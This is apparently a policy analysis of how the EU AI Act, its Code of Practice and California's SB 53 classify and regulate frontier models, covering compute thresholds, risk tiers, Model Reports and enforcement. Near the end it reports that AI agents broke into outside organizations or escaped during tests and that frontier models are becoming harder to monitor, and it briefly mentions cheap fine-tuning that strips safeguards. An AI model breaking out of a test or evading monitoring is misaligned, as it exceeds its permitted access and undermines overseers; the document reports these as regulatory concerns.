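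The remaining argument is about the model's nature or reach. The Act defines a systemic risk partly by whether harm can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses and products that use a model. A provider that supplied a very capable model to only three research institutes might argue that harm could not spread in this way. The Commission gives no example of a model for which this argument would succeed, and it could reply that harm could still spread if one person stole the model or one institute were careless with it.

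### What happens after the provider makes its case

The provider's duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, so a company can't delay them by making a weak argument. Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If a company notifies the Commission on March 1 and the Commission accepts its arguments on September 1, the company has to follow the rules for systemic-risk models for six months, even though its model turns out not to be one.

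Before rejecting a provider's argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear the provider's response and let the provider see the file. The Commission has to give reasons whichever way it decides. Rejection confirms that the model is classed as a systemic risk and that the duties have applied since the model met the condition.

If the Commission accepts the provider's argument, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the decision is provisional. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if the decision turns out to have rested on seriously incomplete or misleading information. For example, a company that persuaded the Commission by showing that its model was weak at programming would have to notify it again if later training made the model highly skilled at programming. The Commission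 could then reverse its decision.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any provider had successfully argued against classification. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but not providers' arguments or the decisions on them. If a model known to exceed 10^25 operations were missing from the list, the Commission might have accepted its provider's arguments, or the provider might never have notified the Commission. Publishing a short summary of each accepted argument would help other companies judge their own chances and let independent researchers check the reasoning.

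### How the Commission can designate a smaller model

The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk regardless of compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models. To do so, it has to conclude, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

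The criteria include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use, according to the recital reproduced in *Chapter V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant provisions. In an older set of answers, the European Commission also lists evaluations of the model's capabilities. The Commission has since said that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software and other tools.

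Some of these criteria measure danger, and others measure how many people a failure would affect. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations that has modest benchmark scores and 50 million users could be a candidate for designation because of its reach. A model with the same amount of training and few users could also be a candidate if it were unusually able to carry out long computing tasks by itself. Designation addresses Newsom's objection that small models can be dangerous, and none of the three American state laws has an equivalent.

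The weakness of designating models below the compute threshold is that the Commission has to find them first. Providers must notify the Commission of models that meet the threshold, but for models below it, the Commission depends on its own monitoring, the scientific panel and people who report problems. It has begun to build these sources of information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

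The duties of a designated provider start when the Commission informs it of the decision, so it does not face penalties for the period before. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least six months from that decision before asking again.

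The Act gives this right only to designated providers. A company whose model entered the class by crossing 10^25 operations has no right to return two years later and show that the rest of the industry has overtaken it, although the Commission may have left that possibility open in its original decision. This is a gap because high-impact capabilities are relative to other models, so an aging model may no longer meet the legal test.

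### Which computation counts

The threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. The Commission's general rule in its guidelines is that providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to include and exclude.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private artificial training data, including samples that the provider discards | Yes |
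| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing and red-teaming | No |
| Research that only teaches staff how to train models better, and failed data experiments | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model for use in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training | No |
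| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Post-training therefore counts toward the threshold. How artificial data is counted can also decide whether a model crosses it. Suppose a company has a model with 400 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens using 4.8 × 10^25 operations. It uses the model to generate 5 trillion tokens of text. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this step takes 4 × 10^24 operations. The company then trains a smaller model with 50 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the generated text, which takes another 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The total for the smaller model is 8.5 × 10^24, below the threshold.

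If the company had generated 10 trillion tokens and kept only the better half, the total would be 1.25 × 10^25 and the company would have to notify the Commission. The computing used to train the large model doesn't count in either case, even though much of the small model's ability comes from that training.

The Commission exempts public data because a provider may be unable to distinguish artificial text on the internet from text that people wrote. But read literally, the exemption would also apply if the company published its own generated text, which would cut the total to 4.5 × 10^24 without changing the model. The Commission could object that the company knew where the data came from, and the general rule about counting everything that contributes to capabilities would support that objection.

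New York's June 2025 bill had a separate, lower threshold for distilled models. The AI Act has no such threshold, so a small model that had learned most of its skills from a leading one would count as a systemic risk only if the Commission designated it.

Providers may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design. They must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips do low-precision arithmetic faster, so a company that trains at low precision reaches the threshold with less chip time.

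The estimate must be, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 operations could have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could therefore be acceptable for a model that is actually over the 10^25 threshold. Because the presumption depends on the actual amount, a provider that made such an estimate for such a model would be in breach without knowing it. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, and this provider would need those records to show that it had acted in good faith. A cautious provider would notify the Commission if its estimate were between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25.

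### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Thousands of companies adapt models that others have built. The Commission considers such a company to be the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A proportion makes more sense than a fixed number because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data.

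If the original model is classed as a systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the new provider must notify the Commission. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A systemic-risk model with the same size and training as Llama 3.1 405B would take 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. To use a third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25, a company would have to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier for SB 1047, this would cost about $18 million.

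| Compute used for the modification | Additional training tokens | Provider, if it knows the original's compute? | Provider, if it cannot know or estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^24 | 0.4 trillion | No | No |
| 5 × 10^24 | 2.1 trillion | No | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.2 trillion | Yes | Yes |

In the middle row, the same modification has different legal results depending on what the company knows. Developers who publish their training figures, as Meta did, therefore help everyone who adapts their models.

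The rule can also leave nobody responsible for notifying the Commission about a model above the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The first company's own model is below the threshold, and the second company is not a provider under the rough test because it used less than a third of the original compute. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the second company as a provider if it significantly changed the model's capabilities.

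The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's compute. The rule does not cover fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, which can cost a few dollars. The Commission explains the rule by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification that large will change the risk. This implies that the provider should anticipate smaller modifications when it assesses its model, which is roughly the responsibility SB 1047's supporters wanted developers to have.

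### Whether to raise the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds whenever this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by "delegated act", a Commission measure that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. No California agency has this power under SB 53.

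The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 came from the Commission's own advisers. The JRC (2025), the Commission's in-house research service, coordinated an international pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025 and published six reports on classifying general-purpose models, including the study in which Erben and colleagues recommended the change. The Commission drew on the experts' work for its July 2025 guidelines, which could interpret the threshold but not change it.

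The Digital Omnibus on AI, a simplification law dated July 8, 2026, amended many other parts of the Act but left the threshold in Article 51 at 10^25, as the text consolidated to July 27, 2026 confirms. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the amendments in a marked-up copy.

The case for raising the threshold is that the Act defines the class as models that match the most advanced, and the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above the threshold by June 2025 can hardly all have been at the frontier. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which many companies can now afford. Any company that does such a run must notify the Commission and either comply with the full set of duties or gather evidence for an exception that legislators expected to be rare. If the threshold were 10^26, most of these companies would not have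 to do any of this.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would also mean that a developer that trained a leading model with 8 × 10^25 no longer had to notify the Commission. The Commission would have to find the model and designate it before the duties applied. This matters more as the link between training compute and capability weakens. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much compute the leading models use, which their developers seldom publish. Raising the threshold would do little harm if those models all use far more than 10^26 operations, but if some use less, it would exempt from notification models that the class was created to cover.

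The Commission could reduce the burden on providers of weaker models without taking that risk. It could keep 10^25 as the compute threshold for notification, publish benchmark scores below which it would normally accept that a model is not among the most advanced, and decide those cases quickly. It could also use the same benchmarks to require notification from providers of small but very capable models. This would bring the Act closer to its own legal test, but the Commission would have to settle which benchmarks and scores to use, and disagreement over that question led legislators to choose a compute threshold.

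## The EU AI Act: what a provider must do after classification

The provider of a systemic-risk model has four duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, in addition to the documentation and copyright rules for all general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the text. The provider must:

1. evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, or deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
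2. assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use;
3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures;
4. ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The article adds little to these four clauses. It names no tests, passing scores or particular risks, and it sets no reporting deadline in days. It requires providers to reduce systemic risks but sets no limit on the risk that remains. It also does not expressly ban the release of a model that remains dangerous, which SB 1047 would have done.

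Legislators left the details to codes of practice and, later, to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, a provider may use a code of practice to show compliance, but this gives it less protection. The current Code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Martino Lena (2026) therefore overstates the Code's effect in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* by writing that providers sign it to create a presumption of compliance.

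### How the Code fills in Article 55

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code and published it on July 10, 2025. The Safety and Security chapter covers only systemic-risk models. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the drafting groups say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the chapter's duties.

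That assumption may not last. By June 2025, 12 developers had trained models above the EU threshold, and the chairs cited estimates that there would be hundreds of such models within a few years. A small company that trained a mediocre model with more than 10^25 operations would then face rules written with OpenAI and Google in mind, unless it persuaded the Commission that its model did not belong in the class. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies put less detail in their reports, but they must still do most of the work.

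A provider that signs the chapter first writes a safety framework. The framework describes how the company assesses risks, when it considers them acceptable, which safeguards it adds as a model becomes more capable and who is responsible for each task. Unlike SB 53, the chapter also requires a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk-related capability its models have reached.

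The provider must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Since a provider may have to notify the Commission before training starts, the framework can be due before the model exists. The provider must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it.

Under the Code, the framework has to stay "state-of-the-art", so a company can't keep following an old one after its competitors have found better methods. At least once a year after release, the company has to assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. California has no equivalent of the check on whether staff have followed the framework. Such a requirement would have made OpenAI examine its own compliance in the dispute over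 GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI might still have concluded that it had complied.

### One risk, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at programming and might help criminals break into computer networks. Under the Code, the company follows six steps.

| Step | What the Code decides | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Every signatory must assess cyber offence | Which attack scenarios to consider, and in how much detail |
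| Analyze the risk | Tests must be state of the art and partly open-ended; the provider must estimate the probability and severity of harm | Which tests to run, and whether to give the estimate in numbers or words |
| Set acceptance criteria | There must be measurable levels of capability, called tiers, and a safety margin | Where each tier begins, which safeguards it requires and how large the margin is |
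| Decide whether to proceed | The provider may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Whether the risk is acceptable |
| Add safeguards | They must be appropriate and hold up against people trying to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
| Report to the AI Office | The Model Report must justify the decision | How to make the argument |

A signatory must cover four risks: cyber offence, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider must also search for other systemic risks, taking into account past incidents and warnings from the AI Office. The evaluation group METR used the Code's third draft to build a template for company frameworks around the same four risks.

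For each risk, the provider writes scenarios. In one, a gang with little technical skill might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and demand a ransom. In another, a skilled group might automate attacks on hundreds of companies at once. A provider that considers only the gang will probably estimate much less damage than one that considers both.

The analysis combines test results with outside information, such as incident databases and the abilities of competing models. The provider must work out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a range of probabilities and a sum in euros, but the Code also allows entries such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". If two companies use such words, the AI Office will find it hard to tell which model is more dangerous.

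The Code gives more protection against tests that understate a model's abilities. The provider must report how risky the model is both with its safeguards and when testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. If no independent outsider took part in the tests, the provider must also justify that.

### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

Each provider writes its own risk acceptance criteria in its framework. The Code sets no maximum level of risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of a major cyberattack. For the four mandatory risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's current level, so that the provider plans safeguards for a stronger model before it has one.

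The company in the example might build 50 simulated corporate networks and count how many the model can break into. A model that breaks into at least 20 goes in tier 2, and one that breaks into at least 35 goes in tier 3. The company considers a tier 2 model acceptable with ordinary safeguards, but it allows only vetted customers to use a tier 3 model for security work. The new model breaks into 31 networks.

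The model's score falls in tier 2, but the Code requires the company to add a safety margin before assigning a tier. The company chooses the size of the margin, which must be "appropriate" and allow for tests that miss some of a model's ability, for later improvements and for safeguards that fail. A margin of three networks raises the score to 34 and the model stays in tier 2, while a margin of five raises it to 36 and the model needs the tier 3 safeguards.

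If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not develop, release or use the model until it has fixed the problem. It might restrict access, add safeguards or withdraw a model already on sale, and must then repeat the assessment. SB 53 has no such ban. The Code's ban also covers internal use, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own engineers.

The weakness is that the company applying the ban also defines its key term. Samwald and colleagues address this by requiring the company to describe its criteria and justify how they ensure that each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. If the company had set tier 3 at 50 networks, it would have to explain why a model that broke into 49 needed only ordinary safeguards. California would require it only to describe the threshold and follow it.

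SB 1047 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but a court would have decided what was unreasonable, possibly after a disaster. Under the Code, the provider has to make its case to a regulator at about the time of release. That gives officials a chance to object before anyone is hurt, but only if they can read the argument quickly and know enough to find its flaws.

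### How the Model Report compares with a safety case

The provider makes this argument in the Model Report, a separate document for each model or group of closely related models. Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", it has to give:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
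- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

For the model in the example, the company might report the score of 31 and a margin of five, and explain that it therefore applied the tier 3 safeguards. It could add that outside testers spent two weeks trying to get past those safeguards and failed. It might say the justification would no longer hold if someone published a reliable way around the vetting, or if further training raised the score sharply. If either happened, the company would have to update the report.

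This is close to a safety case, because the company makes a claim about safety, supports it with evidence and identifies what would undermine it. The rest of the Model Report contains the evidence, including all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official reading the samples could notice, for instance, that the model failed some of the simulated attacks only because a test network had crashed.

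A Model Report can still fall short of a good safety case. The Code does not require the provider to link each claim to its evidence, so it could submit hundreds of pages of results with a weak argument. A safety case also concerns a particular use, while one Model Report covers every version of the model and all its expected uses. An argument that works for a chatbot may fail for an agent that can run commands on a customer's servers. The Code deals with this partly by requiring the provider to update the report when the model's tools or uses change materially.

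The provider also does not need the AI Office to accept its argument before release. It must supply the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. If the office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the provider promptly sends an interim version that includes its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore still be reading the evidence three weeks after customers start using the model.

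Even so, the AI Office receives far more information than any American agency does under the state laws. Under the Code, the provider gives the Office its full reasoning, redacting only what national security laws require. The provider normally has to update the report for its most capable models every six months.

The Code requires less public disclosure than California law. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and summaries of their assessments, though they may redact some material. Signatories of the Code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A researcher outside government might learn more about a model from what the company publishes under California law.

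### Security, incidents and responsibility inside the company

Under the Code's security rules, a provider first sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, such as criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The Code then lists specific protections. A provider may replace one with another that achieves the same purpose, but must justify the change in its Model Report. The rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption will matter more if open models keep improving.

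The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for serious incidents. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
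| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of the resolution. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the EU's for most incidents, but New York does not require a follow-up.

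The Code also covers who is responsible for safety inside a company. The senior executive responsible for monitoring risk should not also run research or product development, where there is pressure to release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of these rules, divides the work into overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risk, and provides a checklist for companies. It describes this allocation of roles as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying.

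### Who signed the Code, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Several others, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, are not known for training frontier models, and a company without a systemic-risk model doesn't need the safety chapter.

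xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta did not sign the Code. According to TechInformed, the company considered it too restrictive and thought it set Europe "down the wrong path". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are not on the Commission's list of signatories either.

A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The article gives no examples. *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a policy analysis by the Dutch organization ALLAI, calls the Code the "default and straightforward means" of showing compliance.

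The Code is likely to influence even companies that reject it, because the Commission has confirmed it as an adequate way to comply and can compare other methods with it. Suppose a company that has not signed the Code tests whether its model can help with cyberattacks but has no safety margin. The Commission could ask what takes the margin's place. The company might have a good answer, perhaps that it applies its strictest safeguards to every model whatever the score, but it would still have to explain how its approach compares with the Code.

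As the Code took effect, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission accepts that signatories may need time to put every measure in place, particularly for cybersecurity. But the Code is voluntary and the legal duties are in Article 55, so a signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code violates the Act only if it has not met the Act's requirements by other means.

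### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, request changes and restrict a model's access to the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine for refusing a request for information alone (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

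The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the $1 million that California can seek for a violation of SB 53. A provider can therefore face a far larger penalty in Europe for giving weak reasons for a release than in California for breaking an explicit promise.

Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. On August 24, the office sent its first formal requests for information. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler did not find them that simple. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

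A second set of requests concerned AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken into outside organizations during tests that summer. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, reported on October 9 that the Commission had asked both companies for information. A few days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

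In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Under the Code, an incident or a monitoring problem could undermine the justification in a Model Report, so these questions test whether the companies have kept their justifications up to date.

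On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Both companies could dispute what the Act covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could argue that none of the four duties applies to a model it has not yet released.

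The Commission has a strong reply, because Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development and Article 52 can require them to notify the Commission before training starts. Both duties would make little sense if the Act did not cover anything before release. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion, as worded, also does not obviously protect a company testing a model it already sells.

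### Whether the AI Office can check what providers declare

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders with the support of researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Uuk reports that they argued the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results, and to use all its powers if the companies' answers proved unsatisfactory.

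Martino Lena's criticism is more fundamental, because it would apply even if every declaration were true. The Code requires providers to justify their acceptance criteria but leaves them room to decide what counts as an adequate justification. It also does not cover many choices that look technical but are judgments about which mistakes matter most. One example Martino Lena gives is that OpenAI, when testing GPT-6 Astra, counted the model's refusals as successes because it assumed the model could have done the task.

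In the cyberattack example, the company could honestly count refusals either way, and its choice could decide the model's tier. Suppose the model failed to break into 19 of the 50 networks, but refused to try in six of those cases. If the company counts refusals as successes, the score rises from 31 to 37 and the model is in tier 3 even without a safety margin. If it counts them as failures, the model can remain in tier 2.

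Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast. Lena proposes instead that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which providers make safety judgments. At each point, providers would record what they chose and why, so that officials could compare companies and question the outliers. This would fit the Code well, since it would leave the decisions with providers and make their justifications easier to examine.

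The Code gives outsiders ways to check companies' reports. This is a better defense of it than its supporters' praise, which doesn't show that the reports are reliable. The Code's chairs call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described it as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier models.

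After release, a signatory normally has to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. In the example, an independent team could run its own attack simulations and discover that the model breaks into 45 networks when given better tools. However, the signatory sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and it can withhold this access for a model it shows to be about as safe as an earlier one.

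The Commission can also run its own tests but has few people to do so. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to pay technical experts much more than normal government salaries, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

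With 36 people for 12 providers, the office would have three people per company to read Model Reports, follow incidents, question companies and test models. That might be enough to challenge a few weak justifications each year, particularly if the office compared all providers on one risk at a time and began with those whose tiers were the most lenient. It would not be enough to repeat the companies' evaluations, and there would be fewer staff per company if more providers entered the class.

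## Frontier models trained below the American compute line

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were below that threshold, some well below. The models below the threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

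AI labs usually keep their training compute secret. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the training compute of leading models, tried to work out which models McCandlish meant. Nesov thinks Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish's statement is still consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models being above that threshold, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably was too.

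Past growth in training compute had suggested that leading models would be well over the American threshold by mid-2026. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024, when training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that rate would have brought a leading model to about 6 × 10^26 operations.

### What SB 53 requires for a model below the threshold

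Suppose a company with $3 billion in AI revenue trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and the model is as good as any other at breaking into computer networks. The company's duties under SB 53 depend on what other models it has trained.

If the company has also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it is a large frontier developer and must publish and follow a safety framework. But the framework only has to cover its "frontier models", and a transparency report is required only when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It could therefore release the smaller model without covering it in the framework or publishing a transparency report for it.

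Other duties have the same limit, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that comes from a frontier model. The company would not have to send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own staff's use of the smaller model. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not clearly apply to claims about that model either.

If the company has never trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier developer and has no duties under SB 53, despite its $3 billion in revenue. The result would be the same in New York and Illinois, which use the same compute threshold.

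| Duty under SB 53 | Company has another model above 10^26 | All its models are below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required, but need not cover this model | None |
| Transparency report for this model | None | None |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Only for its frontier models | None |
| Truthful statements about following its framework | Required | None |

A company in the middle column can choose to write a framework that covers all its models. If it then skips a promised test on the smaller model, the state could argue that the company broke its published framework. The company could reply that the act makes the framework binding only for frontier models. That defense would be weaker if the company had told customers that the smaller model passed the test, because large developers must not make misleading statements about following their frameworks.

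Legislators foresaw part of this problem. One finding in the text that AGORA reproduces is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future and require further legislation. The finding does not mention large companies' leading models that are below the threshold. Legislators had already removed models under 10^26 operations from an earlier version of the bill.

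### How the counting rule can decide the outcome

SB 53 counts the operations in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of original training and 5 × 10^25 of later reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is therefore a frontier model. If the act counted only the original run, the model would be below the threshold.

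The act does not specify which parts of reinforcement learning count toward the compute threshold. In this training, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Suppose 3.5 × 10^25 of the operations in the example went into generating attempts and 1.5 × 10^25 into adjusting the parameters.

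| What the developer counts | Total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Original training and parameter adjustments | 7.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Original training and all reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The last row is the best reading of the act, because a model can't learn from attempts it never made. But the act doesn't expressly exclude the middle row, which a developer might prefer.

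Artificial training data raises a similar question. Suppose a company uses a model with 500 billion active parameters to generate 20 trillion tokens of text, which takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. It then trains a smaller model on that text, using another 8.5 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 if generating the text counts and 8.5 × 10^25 if it doesn't. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private artificial data toward the EU threshold, but SB 53 does not mention it.

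The rule also counts a large model's original training compute when a company fine-tunes that model, but apparently not when the company distills it into a new, smaller one. A lightly fine-tuned version of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations is therefore still a frontier model. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly by distillation from the larger Mythos 5.

A model can become a frontier model through updates. If a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, then adds 1.5 × 10^25 in the spring and another 10^25 in the autumn, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^26. The autumn version therefore crosses the threshold, although it may differ little from the spring version.

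When two companies share a model's training, there may be nobody to hold responsible. Suppose one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds reinforcement learning that uses 5 × 10^25 more. The final model appears to be a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the compute the company itself used or intended to use.

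Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that companies might deliberately stay just below 10^26 operations. A developer that has used 9.7 × 10^25 operations on a model could end its reinforcement learning early, or start a new model instead of updating the old one. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that a company could also stay below the threshold less deliberately, because efficient training methods may leave it no reason to cross it.

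### Who can check the count

SB 53 does not require developers to report how much compute they used. A company that decides its model is below the threshold does not have to tell the state, and the basic transparency report would not reveal a mistake. The Attorney General can demand records in an investigation, but would need some reason to start one.

Even an informed outsider can misjudge training compute by a wide margin. Before the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American threshold. In backslashN's thread, Nesov cut the estimate of the hardware behind them from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000, and of their active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. An official relying on the earlier guess would have wrongly assumed that SB 53 covered these models.

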